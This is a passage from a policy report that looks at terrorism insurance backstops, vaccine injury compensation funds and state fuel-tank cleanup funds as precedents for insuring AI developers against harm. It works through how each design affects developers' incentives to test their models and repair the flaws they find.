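|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | About 80% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 56% |
| By maximum payout for property | 75% | 41% |
| By maximum payout for liability | 68% | 77% |

Most businesses still buy some terrorism cover, but policies that insure a large share of the country's commercial property do not include it. The Federal Insurance Office cannot tell why. An advisory committee has suggested that some customers have merely moved to other kinds of insurer.

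Terrorism cover is cheap. Insurers that charge for it allocate 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's premium to it, and policies that account for about 31% of premiums include it free. The insurance broker Aon told the Treasury that the price of terrorism cover for property had fallen by about 80% since the program began. Aon earns money from arranging such policies and supports the program, but prices are also low in the data that insurers must report.

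The evidence that the program caused this recovery is weaker, because insurers might have returned anyway as their fear of another attack faded and their models improved. The best evidence that they depend on the government comes from periods when the program was close to expiring. A coalition of businesses that buy terrorism cover says its members then received policies with "springing exclusions", which would cancel the cover if the program ended. Congress let the program lapse for 12 days in January 2015, but that was too short to show what insurers would do without it.

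No one knows how well the program would work after an attack, because the Treasury has never certified one, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Insurers have collected about $77 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003 without a certified loss. Pool Re has paid claims after more than a dozen attacks, including the Bishopsgate bombing and the 1996 Manchester bombing. But it has never needed a loan from the British Treasury, so the government's part of that scheme is also untested.

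### Whether public money displaced private insurance

A free government guarantee could discourage private firms from selling the same protection. Congress wanted the program to give private insurers time to develop an alternative. More than 20 years later, the Congressional Research Service sees little sign of a lasting private alternative.

Private terrorism reinsurance has nevertheless grown. The Treasury estimated in 2006, and again in 2014, that reinsurers could cover $6 billion to $8 billion of terrorism losses. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorist attack. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the Treasury began collecting data directly from insurers in 2016. Insurers bought this reinsurance to cover their deductibles and the 20% of losses they pay above them. Reinsurers have little chance of selling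 cover for the other 80% because the government provides it free.

Some insurers also sell terrorism policies without federal support. In 2025 these brought in $212 million in premiums, about a quarter of the total for policies that cover only terrorism. They cost an average of $54,731, compared with $45,044 for policies with federal support. The lack of support may explain the higher price, but these policies may also cover larger or riskier properties.

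Congress has reduced the government's role without driving insurers away. Between 2015 and 2020, it raised the industry losses needed before the government pays from $100 million to $200 million and cut the government's share from 85% to 80%. The Federal Insurance Office observed no disruption. This suggests that a government could start with a generous backstop and gradually reduce it, but not that it could end it completely.

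### Cheap cover gives firms little reason to look for faults

Congress requires the Treasury to report regularly on terrorism insurance, including whether it is available and affordable, but not on whether insured businesses take more or fewer precautions. Evidence on moral hazard in the American program therefore has to come mainly from prices.

Insurers charge more where they expect more danger. When they charge for terrorism in workers' compensation policies, that charge makes up 19% of the premium in Washington, D.C., and 0.3% in Vermont. But an employer cannot easily move out of Washington to save on insurance.

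Better security usually saves a building's owner very little on terrorism insurance. When terrorism cover is part of a broader policy, it costs an average of $27 a year for each $1 million of cover, or $1,350 for a building insured for $50 million. If the owner halved the risk and the insurer passed on the full benefit, the owner would save $675 a year. Owners of likely targets have more to gain because they often buy separate terrorism policies, which cost an average of $554 per $1 million. Halving the risk could save them almost $14,000 a year on the same amount of cover, though that would still pay for very little security.

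Weak incentives to take precautions may do less harm in terrorism than they would in AI. If a building's owner installs barriers, terrorists may attack another building instead, so some of the risk the owner avoids falls on someone else. A developer that repairs a dangerous model does not shift the risk to a competitor.

A free backstop could even undo the effect of a premium that rewards testing. If its premium depends on testing, the developer with $20 million that must carry $100 million of cover expects to pay $3.0 million without a test and $1.4 million with one, so it tests.

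Now suppose the government pays 80% of the part of any claim above $20 million and charges nothing for this. On a $100 million claim, the insurer pays the first $20 million and 20% of the other $80 million, or $36 million in all. A developer that has not tested has a 3% chance of such a claim, so its fair premium falls to about $1.1 million. That is less than the cost of testing and repairing, so the developer stops testing.

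| How the government charges for its share | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and repairing |
|---|---|---|
| No government share | $3.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Free | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| $1.9 million from every developer | $3.0 million | $3.3 million |
| $1.9 million, waived after testing and repair | $3.0 million | $1.4 million |

Charging every developer the same amount in advance protects taxpayers but does not restore the incentive to test. To do that, the government has to charge less to developers that have tested their models and fixed the flaws they found, as a good insurer would. A surcharge after the loss would encourage testing even less, because the developer would pay only a small part of it.

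### Making a test a condition of cover

A government that cannot set such precise prices could instead back a policy only if the developer has tested its model. The terrorism program already attaches conditions to its payments. Insurers must tell customers how much the terrorism cover costs and how much of a loss the government would bear, and must handle claims properly. None of these conditions concerns the customer's own security.

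With this condition and a free backstop, the developer with $20 million would have to spend $0.2 million on the test. In the example, victims have a 30% chance of making a developer pay if it never tested, but a 90% chance if it tested, found the flaw and left it in. In the second case, the insurer would expect to pay 90% of $36 million, or $32.4 million. A premium that large is more than the developer owns, so it would spend $12 million on the repair instead. This works only if the insurer learns the test result and the law or customers require the developer to have insurance. A developer that could operate without insurance would still expect to lose only $0.6 million by not testing.

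The government would also have to decide what happens when a developer skips the required test. If the insurer could then refuse to pay after an accident, the victims would lose their compensation. If the insurer paid them and then sued the developer, it could recover no more than the developer owned. Checking for the test before the policy began would be better, though somebody would have to judge whether the test was good enough.

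That judgment would be hardest for a company like the pharmacy company, which would have to close if a thorough test revealed the dosing fault. If it could choose its own test, it would have a strong reason to leave out patients with failing kidneys. For the company to survive an honest test, the program would have to help pay for the repair as well as the victims' claims.

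## Vaccine injury funds: a levy pays victims without proof of fault

The United States compensates vaccine injuries largely without private insurers, which pay first under the nuclear and terrorism programs. People with certain injuries claim from a public fund, financed by a levy on each dose, and don't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Congress created the fund in 1986, after fear of lawsuits had twice threatened the vaccine supply.

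### A vaccine that no insurer would cover

In 1976 a strain of swine flu killed an American army recruit, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the four vaccine manufacturers because they were worried about baseless claims as well as real injuries, as Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg recount in *Legislation*, a chapter of their book *The Swine Flu Affair*. If tens of millions of people are vaccinated, many will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and defending even a groundless lawsuit is expensive. The medical risks looked small, and some members of Congress accused the insurers of exploiting the emergency.

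Under pressure from Congress, the insurers proposed three pools in July. Only one was a complete plan, and its sponsors could not find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. On 30 July they said they would not insure the vaccine on any terms. Meanwhile, 100 million doses sat in vats because the manufacturers would not prepare them for use without insurance.

Less than two weeks later, Congress passed a law requiring anyone injured to claim from the federal government, which could then recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract. Because the government would handle the claims, insurers were willing to cover the remaining risk. GAO (1979) reported that they sold the manufacturers $220 million of cover for $8.7 million. The manufacturers insured the first $10 million of losses themselves. The government paid for both the premium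 and the self-insurance, so the manufacturers bore almost none of the cost of the risk.

The program ended that December, after about 45 million vaccinations, because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The law had let the program go ahead, but victims were not compensated quickly. Two years after the program ended, the government had paid only 11 claims, worth about $36,600 in total, and 2,959 were still pending. The number of claims eventually reached almost 4,000, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981).

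### Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine

The second episode concerned DTP, a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Television programs in the late 1970s and 1980s alarmed parents about its side effects, and some sued. DTP lawsuits rose from one in 1979 to 255 by 1986, according to Shot of Prevention's *How the Fall of Vaccine Manufacturers Could Impact Public Health*. In 1984 plaintiffs claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's revenue from the vaccine, according to a researcher quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Plaintiffs can claim far more than they receive, and most of these cases failed, but the manufacturers still had to pay their lawyers.

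A dose of DTP vaccine cost $2.80 in 1984. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that by 1986 Lederle, at one time the vaccine's only commercial distributor, was charging $11.40.

Shot of Prevention, a blog that advocates vaccination, also blames lawsuits for a fall in the number of vaccine manufacturers from 26 in 1967 to 3 in 1986. Lawsuits can't explain all of this, because the count starts 12 years before the first DTP lawsuit on the blog's list. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality also drove companies out of American vaccine markets. There is better evidence that liability raised prices. Lederle later cut its price to $5.41 and attributed the cut to a drop in lawsuits. But buyers were still paying for injuries, now mostly through a new federal tax of $4.56 per dose, which left the total only 13% below the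 1986 price.

### How a claim works

That tax paid for the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which Congress created in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Suppose a woman has a flu shot and a day later can hardly move her shoulder. Before she can sue the manufacturer or the nurse who gave the shot for more than $1,000, she must file a petition against the secretary of health and human services. Government medical staff review her records, Justice Department lawyers represent the secretary, and one of eight "special masters", who act much like judges, decides the case (Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026)).

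The special master starts with the Vaccine Injury Table, an official list of 14 injuries associated with 16 types of vaccine. For each injury, the table gives the period within which symptoms must begin. If the woman's injury is in the table and began in time, the special master must presume that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. If it isn't in the table, she has to show how the vaccine could have caused the injury, that it did so in her case, and that the timing fits.

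If a claimant wins, the fund pays her medical costs and lost earnings without a fixed limit, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The family of someone who dies receives $250,000. Congress has never raised either amount. The program pays no punitive damages. It pays the claimant's lawyer even if she loses, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her claim.

She can reject the decision and sue the manufacturer instead, although the Act limits what she can sue for. She can also withdraw her petition and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days. If she accepts the award, she gives up the right to sue.

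The tax is now $0.75 for each disease that a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health research organization KFF. In that fiscal year the fund spent $314 million, more than the $131 million it received from the tax. It also received $169 million in interest.

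### Who gets paid, and how long it takes

By August 2026 the program had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310, about half. It had paid $5.0 billion to petitioners and $0.65 billion to lawyers, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration, which helps run the program. Petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 led to about two successful claims for every million doses distributed.

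Claimants now succeed far more often than they used to. In fiscal year 2025 the program compensated 80% of the petitions it decided. But the average award fell from $926,000 in 2000 to $138,000 in 2025, partly because the government added shoulder injuries, which are usually less serious than brain damage, to the table in 2017. Congress designed the program for children, but adults filed about 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025 (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*).

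About 60% of the program's awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling saves both sides time and legal costs, but it makes the awards a poor record of which vaccines are dangerous.

The special masters take two to three years on average to decide a petition, though a petitioner may leave the program after 240 days. In September 2025 more than 3,400 petitions were pending, or about 425 for each special master. People filed 62% more petitions that year than ten years earlier, but the law still allows only eight special masters.

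The program has worked better for large groups of similar claims. In the early 2000s, thousands of families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The special masters examined the scientific question in a joint proceeding and found no credible evidence of a link. Largely as a result, the program dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. Ordinary courts might have had to hear the same experts in each case.

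### A second program that has paid few people

A different program, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), covers COVID-19 vaccines. Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, because it feared that companies would otherwise refuse to make them. Congress also protected the companies from most lawsuits.

| | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special master | Health department staff |
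| Pays claimants' lawyers | Yes | No |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Annual federal budget |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (1.9%) |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the second program had paid 90 of 149 eligible claims through June 2026. Most awards were under $10,000, although one person received $5.9 million. Another 6,756 claims were waiting for a decision.

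Missed deadlines and missing records account for 73% of the program's refusals. It refused 2,673 claims because people filed more than one year after the vaccination, and 3,081 because they had not sent the required medical records. It refused another 1,682 because the evidence fell short or the injury did not qualify. COVID-19 vaccines have no table of presumed injuries, so each claimant has to prove the cause, and the fund does not pay for a lawyer. Most claimants who fail cannot sue the manufacturer either.

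Both programs give manufacturers strong protection from lawsuits, but injured people do much better under the first. Protecting an industry therefore doesn't guarantee that its victims will be compensated, which depends on how the fund treats their claims.

### What the shield did to manufacturers' reasons to look for harm

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court decided how far the 1986 Act protects manufacturers. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents said a DTP shot gave her seizures as a baby. After the vaccine program rejected their claim, they sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The Act bars lawsuits over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect was avoidable if a safer vaccine was possible.

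The Court ruled against the parents in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*. Scalia (2011), writing for six justices, reasoned that the word "unavoidable" would protect nobody on the parents' reading, because a different design could always avoid a vaccine's side effects. The Act mentions faulty manufacture and poor warnings but not faulty design, so he concluded that Congress had left design to regulators and federal research programs. He also argued that taxing vaccines while still letting people sue over their design would hardly have brought manufacturers back to the market.

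Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued in dissent that the Act protected a manufacturer only if it could show that no safer design was feasible. Regulators decide whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell, but they do not generally require the manufacturer to look for a safer one. Competition may not force it to look either, since many vaccines have only one or two manufacturers. Sotomayor therefore warned that nobody would make manufacturers keep their designs up to date with science.

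The Act gives manufacturers more reason to disclose harm than to discover it. They are still liable for badly made batches and, in some cases, for inadequate warnings. A manufacturer that follows federal rules is usually protected from claims about warnings, but it can lose that protection if it deliberately hides safety information from the government. A manufacturer that has never studied a possible side effect has no findings to hide. Manufacturers also pay the same tax per dose whether their vaccines injure many people or none.

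In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm investigates because it risks a fine if someone else finds the problem. The Act removes most of this risk for flaws in a vaccine's design, so the firm has less reason to look for them. The firm also has less reason to avoid looking, because people injured by the vaccine mostly claim from the fund, which makes a damaging study less dangerous to the firm.

There is no clear evidence that manufacturers searched less for flaws after a 1986 law limited their liability. American doctors switched in the 1990s from DTP to DTaP, a newer vaccine that causes less pain and fever, so the law did not stop a safer design from reaching the market. But the earlier lawsuits may have encouraged companies to develop it. The threat of lawsuits did not reliably increase research either. A National Academies study found that large drug companies generally devoted a falling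 share of their research spending to vaccines and similar products during the 1970s and early 1980s, while lawsuits became more common.

### Public agencies took over much of the search

Manufacturers must test a vaccine on people before regulators will approve it, but these trials can miss rare injuries. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, there is a 74% chance that no cases will occur in a trial that gives the vaccine to 30,000 people. Somebody therefore has to keep checking for injuries after the vaccine goes on sale.

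In 1980, before the Act, GAO's *Discussion of Selected Issues Affecting Federal Immunization Activities* concluded that the government's monitoring systems were of limited value in showing a vaccine's risks. The Act required doctors and manufacturers to report certain health problems that follow vaccination. Since 1990 these reports have gone to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which also accepts reports from patients and their families.

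VAERS can give an early warning, but it can't show that a vaccine caused an illness. Many reported illnesses are coincidences, many real injuries go unreported, and it doesn't count people who had the same illness without the vaccine. To address this, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with several large health care organizations. Researchers use these organizations' medical records to compare how often an illness occurs in people who have and haven't recently had a vaccine.

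In 1999 VAERS reports suggested that a new vaccine against rotavirus, a stomach infection, was causing a dangerous bowel obstruction in some babies. Further studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine about 14 months after its approval. Finding the problem did not require any parent to sue or the manufacturer to volunteer evidence against itself.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

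A public search depends on the officials who run it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had founded an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in 2025. That year he accused the VICP of "inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", without giving evidence, and promised to overhaul it.

In October 2026, the US health department announced measures to improve how the government identifies and investigates health problems after vaccination (HHS, 2026). They include a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, changes to VAERS, and a requirement that electronic health records include these problems. The department also proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

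Payment would probably produce more reports, and some might reveal real injuries. But VAERS would still be unable to separate injuries from coincidences, which is its main weakness. Researchers would need to investigate any new pattern with data like the Datalink's, and the public would need to trust their findings.

Kennedy also wants the VICP to compensate more conditions, including autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. Some of his allies would add as many as 300 conditions to the table. KFF reports concern that adding common conditions could bankrupt the fund. About 9,300 awards of $500,000 each would use up its September 2025 balance. The secretary must consult an expert commission and the public before changing the table, and opponents could challenge the change in court.

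He has more freedom with the second program. The department plans to create a table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July that the proposal was due in November, with public comments until January 2027. A table would make it easier to prove that a vaccine or treatment caused a listed injury, but by itself it would not help the 2,633 people whose COVID-19 claims the program refused because they filed late.

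Congress could fix more of the problems. A bill last introduced in 2022–2023 would have added special masters, raised the limits on awards and moved COVID-19 vaccines into the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), but it did not pass.

### How well the vaccine model fits AI

The closest equivalent to a levy on each vaccine dose would be a small charge on each use of an AI model, such as each conversation. Like Pool Re's premiums, it would raise money before a loss, while small developers were still in business.

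A table of presumed injuries is harder to copy, because someone has to know about an injury before listing it. The pharmacy company's patients would have the most trouble at the start, before anyone had connected overdoses with the assistant. They would have to prove the cause themselves, though the pharmacies' chat logs would help. By the time officials added the injury to the table, the company might have repaired or replaced the assistant. The government took about two years to add shoulder injuries after first publishing the proposal, and many AI products change completely in that time.

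The joint proceeding on autism is a better precedent. If hundreds of developers had adapted the same flawed base model, a special court could decide once whether the flaw caused a particular kind of harm. But that ruling would not reduce the losses, and a fund for AI could face all of them in the same year.

Public monitoring would be difficult too. The Datalink works because millions of people receive the same vaccine and their medical records show when they received it. A small developer's product may have few users, and hospitals don't record which chatbot a patient consulted. The makers of widely used base models have far more data, but it might not reveal a fault introduced by someone else's fine-tuning.

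The most important difference is that the law requires vaccine manufacturers to test their products before selling them. Congress could weaken the threat of lawsuits and manufacturers would still have to run trials. Small AI developers usually have no such obligation, so the threat of lawsuits is one of their few legal reasons to test.

For the uninsured developer with $20 million, testing already costs $0.8 million more than not testing. If a fund paid all the victims and they could not sue, the developer would owe the levy whether or not it tested, and the difference would grow to $1.4 million, the full cost of testing and repairing. Barring lawsuits would weaken the developer's incentive to test unless Congress made that protection depend on testing.

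A liability shield might still help a developer that wants to test for its users' sake but fears that lawyers could use the results against it. If the pharmacy company's patients had to claim from a fund, a log of dangerous advice would threaten the company much less. But a vaccine fund compensates injured people and does not pay to redesign or withdraw the product, so the company still could not afford to repair the dosing fault.

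## State clean-up funds for leaking fuel tanks

Since the late 1980s, most American states have run funds that help businesses, mostly gas stations, pay to clean up leaks from their own underground fuel tanks. Unlike a vaccine fund, a tank fund pays for the cleanup when an owner finds a leak, which makes it the closest existing equivalent of discovery cover.

A small gas station typically has two tanks. Before 1990 nearly all tanks were single-walled bare steel, which slowly rusts in wet soil. Nobody can see a leak from above, but an owner can check for one by comparing deliveries with sales, testing the tank under pressure or sampling the soil. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that a small leak typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early to mid-1990s. A leak that nobody finds keeps spreading and can force a town to close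 its wells. Cleaning up a large leak can easily cost more than a small station is worth, which puts the station's owner in the same position as the pharmacy company with $4 million and a $5 million repair.

### Proving in advance that one can pay

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules for fuel tanks. Owners must report a suspected leak within 24 hours and clean up any leak they confirm. They must also show in advance that they can pay for the cleanup and for any harm to other people, which for most gas stations means $1 million per leak. A large oil company can show this by passing a financial test. Other owners can buy insurance, get a guarantee from a bank or rely on a state fund.

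Small owners protested that insurance was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds. By January 1997, 42 states had submitted one for federal approval, according to EPA's *State Funds In Transition* (1997). The funds were raising almost $1.2 billion a year, but they had $2.8 billion in outstanding claims and only $1.3 billion in hand. They are smaller now and mostly in better financial condition. NEIWPCC's *State Funds in Focus* (2025), a presentation from an interstate water commission, puts their revenue at about $710 million a year and their outstanding claims at $58 million.

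Most of the money comes from a tax on motor fuel, typically about one cent a gallon. The owner usually pays only a flat fee of about $100 a year for each tank. In Michigan in the early 1990s, about 9% of operating sites reported a leak each year. At $100,000 a leak, the average cost is almost $9,000 a year per site, compared with $300 in fees from an owner with three tanks.

### How three funds paid

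In Texas, the fund covered leaks only from registered tanks, and the owner had to get the state's approval for the cleanup and hire licensed engineers. The owner paid the first $10,000, and the fund reimbursed the rest. State funds generally don't pay for a new tank or for sales lost during the work.

Texas also used the deductible to make owners act quickly. In 1995 it gave them until December 1996 to submit a site assessment, until December 1997 to get a cleanup plan approved, and until December 1998 to meet the plan's goals. The deductible doubled with each missed deadline, so an owner who missed all three had to pay the first $80,000. The fund did not cover leaks reported after the last deadline.

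Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining firms more if they have not investigated, but this does not work on a firm with no money. Texas avoided this problem by threatening to withhold a payment. However, if a fund refuses to pay a poor owner, the leaked fuel may stay in the ground. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues he had heard that, partly for this reason, states did not always use their power to refuse payment to owners who broke the rules.

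Florida made the most generous offer. From 1986 to 1988 it promised to pay the full cost of cleanup for any owner who reported a leak. It also granted these owners amnesty, which environmental audit laws offer to other kinds of business. The state expected fewer than 1,000 reports and received 9,470. This is strong evidence that owners will reveal faults if someone else pays for the repair, although nobody can separate the effect of the money from that of the amnesty. Some owners may already have known about their leaks, so the total doesn't show how many went looking. By 1992 Florida had taken on so many cleanups that its legislature decided to phase out coverage for new leaks. The EPA put the eventual cost at well over $1 billion.

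Idaho's fund was a state insurance company that would cover a tank only after a certified tester had checked it for leaks. Owners had to pay for cleaning up any fuel already in the ground, although the state offered loans that could cover some of this. Once a tank was insured, the fund would pay for any leak that began while the policy was in force, even if the owner found it later. By September 1996 the fund insured 87% of the state's fuel retailers. It had paid only $5.4 million in claims and had $36.7 million left.

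Idaho's fund stayed solvent partly because it did not cover the old leaks that had overwhelmed Florida's. But an owner who suspected an old leak had to test the tank without any promise that the fund would pay to clean up what the test found. A fund for AI would also have to choose whether to cover existing flaws. Many models already in use may have serious ones, so a fund that paid to repair them would probably get its largest bills in its first few years.

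### Michigan's fund runs out of money

Michigan's fund received a tax of seven-eighths of a cent on every gallon of fuel sold. The state declared the fund insolvent in November 1992, rescued it by extending the tax, and declared it insolvent again in April 1995. Owners had until 29 June to submit their last claims.

Some owners who had already hired contractors to clean up their sites learned that the fund might not reimburse them for ten years, if ever. Unpaid contractors began placing liens (legal claims) on owners' property, and small owners feared losing their businesses or homes. For a time, an owner who had trusted the fund and reported a leak was in more financial trouble than one who had never checked for leaks. The state eventually borrowed enough to pay the $150 million in claims the fund had accepted.

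From July 1995, Michigan's tank owners had to buy private insurance or otherwise prove that they could pay for leaks. State law barred suppliers from filling a tank that did not comply, so an owner who did neither could not get fuel to sell. Five insurers competed for the new customers.

### A comparison with Illinois and Indiana

Michigan's change let Yin and colleagues study how private insurance affects leaks. Illinois and Indiana had set up nearly identical funds at about the same time. The Illinois fund also ran out of money, but the state kept it going by raising its fuel tax. Indiana's fund had enough money from the start.

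The study used state records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. For each year, Yin and colleagues divided the number of sites that reported a leak by the total number of sites in the state, including closed ones. They left out 1995 because Michigan switched in the middle of that year.

| Sites reporting a leak each year, per 100 sites | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
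| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks became rarer in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to protect old tanks against rust or close them by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 3.95 leaks per 100 sites and Illinois's by 2.42. The difference of 1.53 is 23% of Michigan's original rate. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so the difference comes to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million.

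These totals are based on the assumption that without the switch, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan started with a higher rate, so it may be more natural to expect the same percentage fall. In that case, its rate would have dropped to about 3.5, and the switch still had a large effect, preventing roughly 2,000 leaks and saving about $250 million.

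Researchers studying insurance often cannot tell whether cover makes people careless or whether careless people buy more cover. This study largely avoids the problem because a state fund cost owners so little that nearly all who could use it did, and careful owners did not sort themselves into private insurance. But only one state in the study made the switch. Yin and colleagues hoped others would repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds to new claims.

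### Why owners replaced old tanks

Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged a basic price of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old.

Yin and colleagues use these prices to work out when an owner should replace three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old. New tanks would cut the premium by about $3,300 a year. Doing the work now instead of next year costs the owner about $2,700, mostly in interest on a $100,000 project. So an owner with private insurance gains about $600 by replacing the tanks now. An owner covered by a state fund would pay the same $2,700 and save nothing on the flat fee.

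The records fit this explanation. At Michigan stations that stayed open throughout the study, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old did not change after the switch. At similar stations, the average rose by 31% in Illinois and 15% in Indiana. About half of Michigan's improvement relative to Illinois came from stations that stayed open. The rest came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak than those that closed in Illinois.

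### Fewer leaks, or fewer that anyone reported

Recorded leaks can fall because tanks leak less or because owners find and report fewer leaks. Only the first protects drinking water. If a scheme for AI reduced the number of reported flaws, that could likewise mean either that systems had fewer flaws or that developers were finding and reporting fewer of them.

Yin and colleagues had no data on unreported leaks, so they argued mainly from owners' incentives. An owner who hid a leak was likely to be caught. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites a year in Michigan and Illinois, owners had to check the ground when they removed a tank, and buyers normally tested a site before buying it. An owner who was caught could be fined $11,000 a day, and the insurer could cancel the policy. Reporting an insured leak cost the owner a deductible, usually $5,000 or $10,000, and a somewhat higher premium. EPA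 officials said they had no evidence that privately insured owners reported fewer of their leaks.

Reporting a leak was cheap only if the insurer would pay. Tanks take years to rust through, so many leaks found in the late 1990s must have started before the owners bought private insurance. The EPA later examined 25 private policies, in a study attached to *The Report* (2013) by the Michigan Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board. All were claims-made policies, which typically exclude leaks that began before a set date. One covered a tank from 1961, but only for leaks that began after August 2002. Some policies paid to clean up a confirmed leak but not for the tests that confirmed it.

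Michigan surveyed 556 owners in 2009, and 62 replied. Twenty of them described how their insurers had handled a claim. The insurers had paid ten claims in full, rejected seven and partly rejected three. Owners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true share of rejections could be much lower. Even so, owners had less reason to look for old leaks after 1995 than before, because the state fund would have paid for the cleanup and a private insurer might not.

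The fund's closing could also have distorted the comparison. In 1992, and again in 1995, Michigan's owners learned that they would soon be unable to claim. Owners who suspected a leak had good reason to look for it before the deadline. A rush of early discoveries would raise Michigan's rate before the switch and leave fewer old leaks to find afterwards, even if no tank became safer. Yin and colleagues don't consider this explanation, though they do consider hidden leaks and changes in how fast steel rusts.

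There is also good evidence that tanks actually leaked less. Stations that stayed open in Michigan cut their tanks by 16%, while the number barely changed in the other two states. Owners had to check the ground when they removed a tank, so these removals should have revealed more leaks. Stations that were going to close also reported leaks almost twice as often in Michigan as in Illinois, so their owners were not all shutting down quietly to avoid a cleanup. Risk-based premiums probably prevented many leaks, but the estimate of 3,200 is more likely to be too high than too low.

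### Small stations that insurers did not want

In 1997 three insurers quoted prices for a site with three tanks. For new fiberglass tanks, they quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year. For bare steel tanks from 1975 with no rust protection, two quoted $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused to insure them.

An owner with such tanks had to replace them, pay the high price or close. Yet Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still operating fell from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. Private insurance seems to have changed which stations closed, and when. Many Illinois sites kept their old tanks until the federal deadline at the end of 1998 and then closed. In Michigan, most sites with old tanks had already closed or improved them by then. These figures don't show how many of the owners were small, or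 how many would have stayed open with a loan for new tanks.

Washington State helped some of these owners directly, with grants of up to $150,000 for remote gas stations that their communities depended on. Up to half of each grant could pay for cleanup. The state first checked that each business was likely to survive. Of the 112 businesses and local governments that received grants, only three had closed for financial reasons by 1997.

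### Charging for the risk without punishing the discovery

Michigan eventually returned to a public fund. In 2013 the Michigan Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, whose members included representatives of fuel companies and an environmental group, argued that private insurance did not reliably get leaks cleaned up. It also complained that the state was still collecting the fuel tax but spending part of it on unrelated programs. The new fund pays up to $1 million per claim for leaks found and reported since 30 December 2014, according to the Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority's *Submitting an MUSTA cleanup fund claim*. For older leaks, a separate program pays only half the cost, up to $50,000, according to the consultant Pinnacle EMS's guide *UST Fund Updates*.

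A public fund can charge risk-based prices, so Michigan's return to one need not bring back flat fees. In the 1990s West Virginia's state fund charged $340 a year for a tank up to four years old and $1,750 for one 20 years old or more, both with a $5,000 deductible. Michigan's switch to private insurance in 1995 changed both who ran the scheme and how it set prices, so the study cannot separate the two effects, but Yin and colleagues' explanation depends on the prices.

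Prices like these are easier to set for tanks than for AI models. An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, but a form would not have revealed the pharmacy assistant's dosing fault. Contributions to an AI pool would therefore have to depend partly on whether, and how well, a developer had tested its model.

Zurich's prices also show how an insurer can charge for risk without discouraging owners from looking for leaks. A tank's type and age could change the premium tenfold, but a past leak added only 20% before the owner cleaned it up and 10% afterward. For a station paying $1,320 a year, the extra 10% was $132. The owner had a strong reason to replace an old tank, and had little reason to avoid finding a leak as long as the insurer would pay for the cleanup.

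## Legal protection for firms that look for their own faults

A tank fund encourages owners to look for leaks by paying to clean up what they find. A government can also reduce penalties for faults that firms find and report themselves, which requires no fund. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most American states have tried this with pollution, and several recent bills would offer AI developers some form of legal protection.

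### The EPA's offer to polluters

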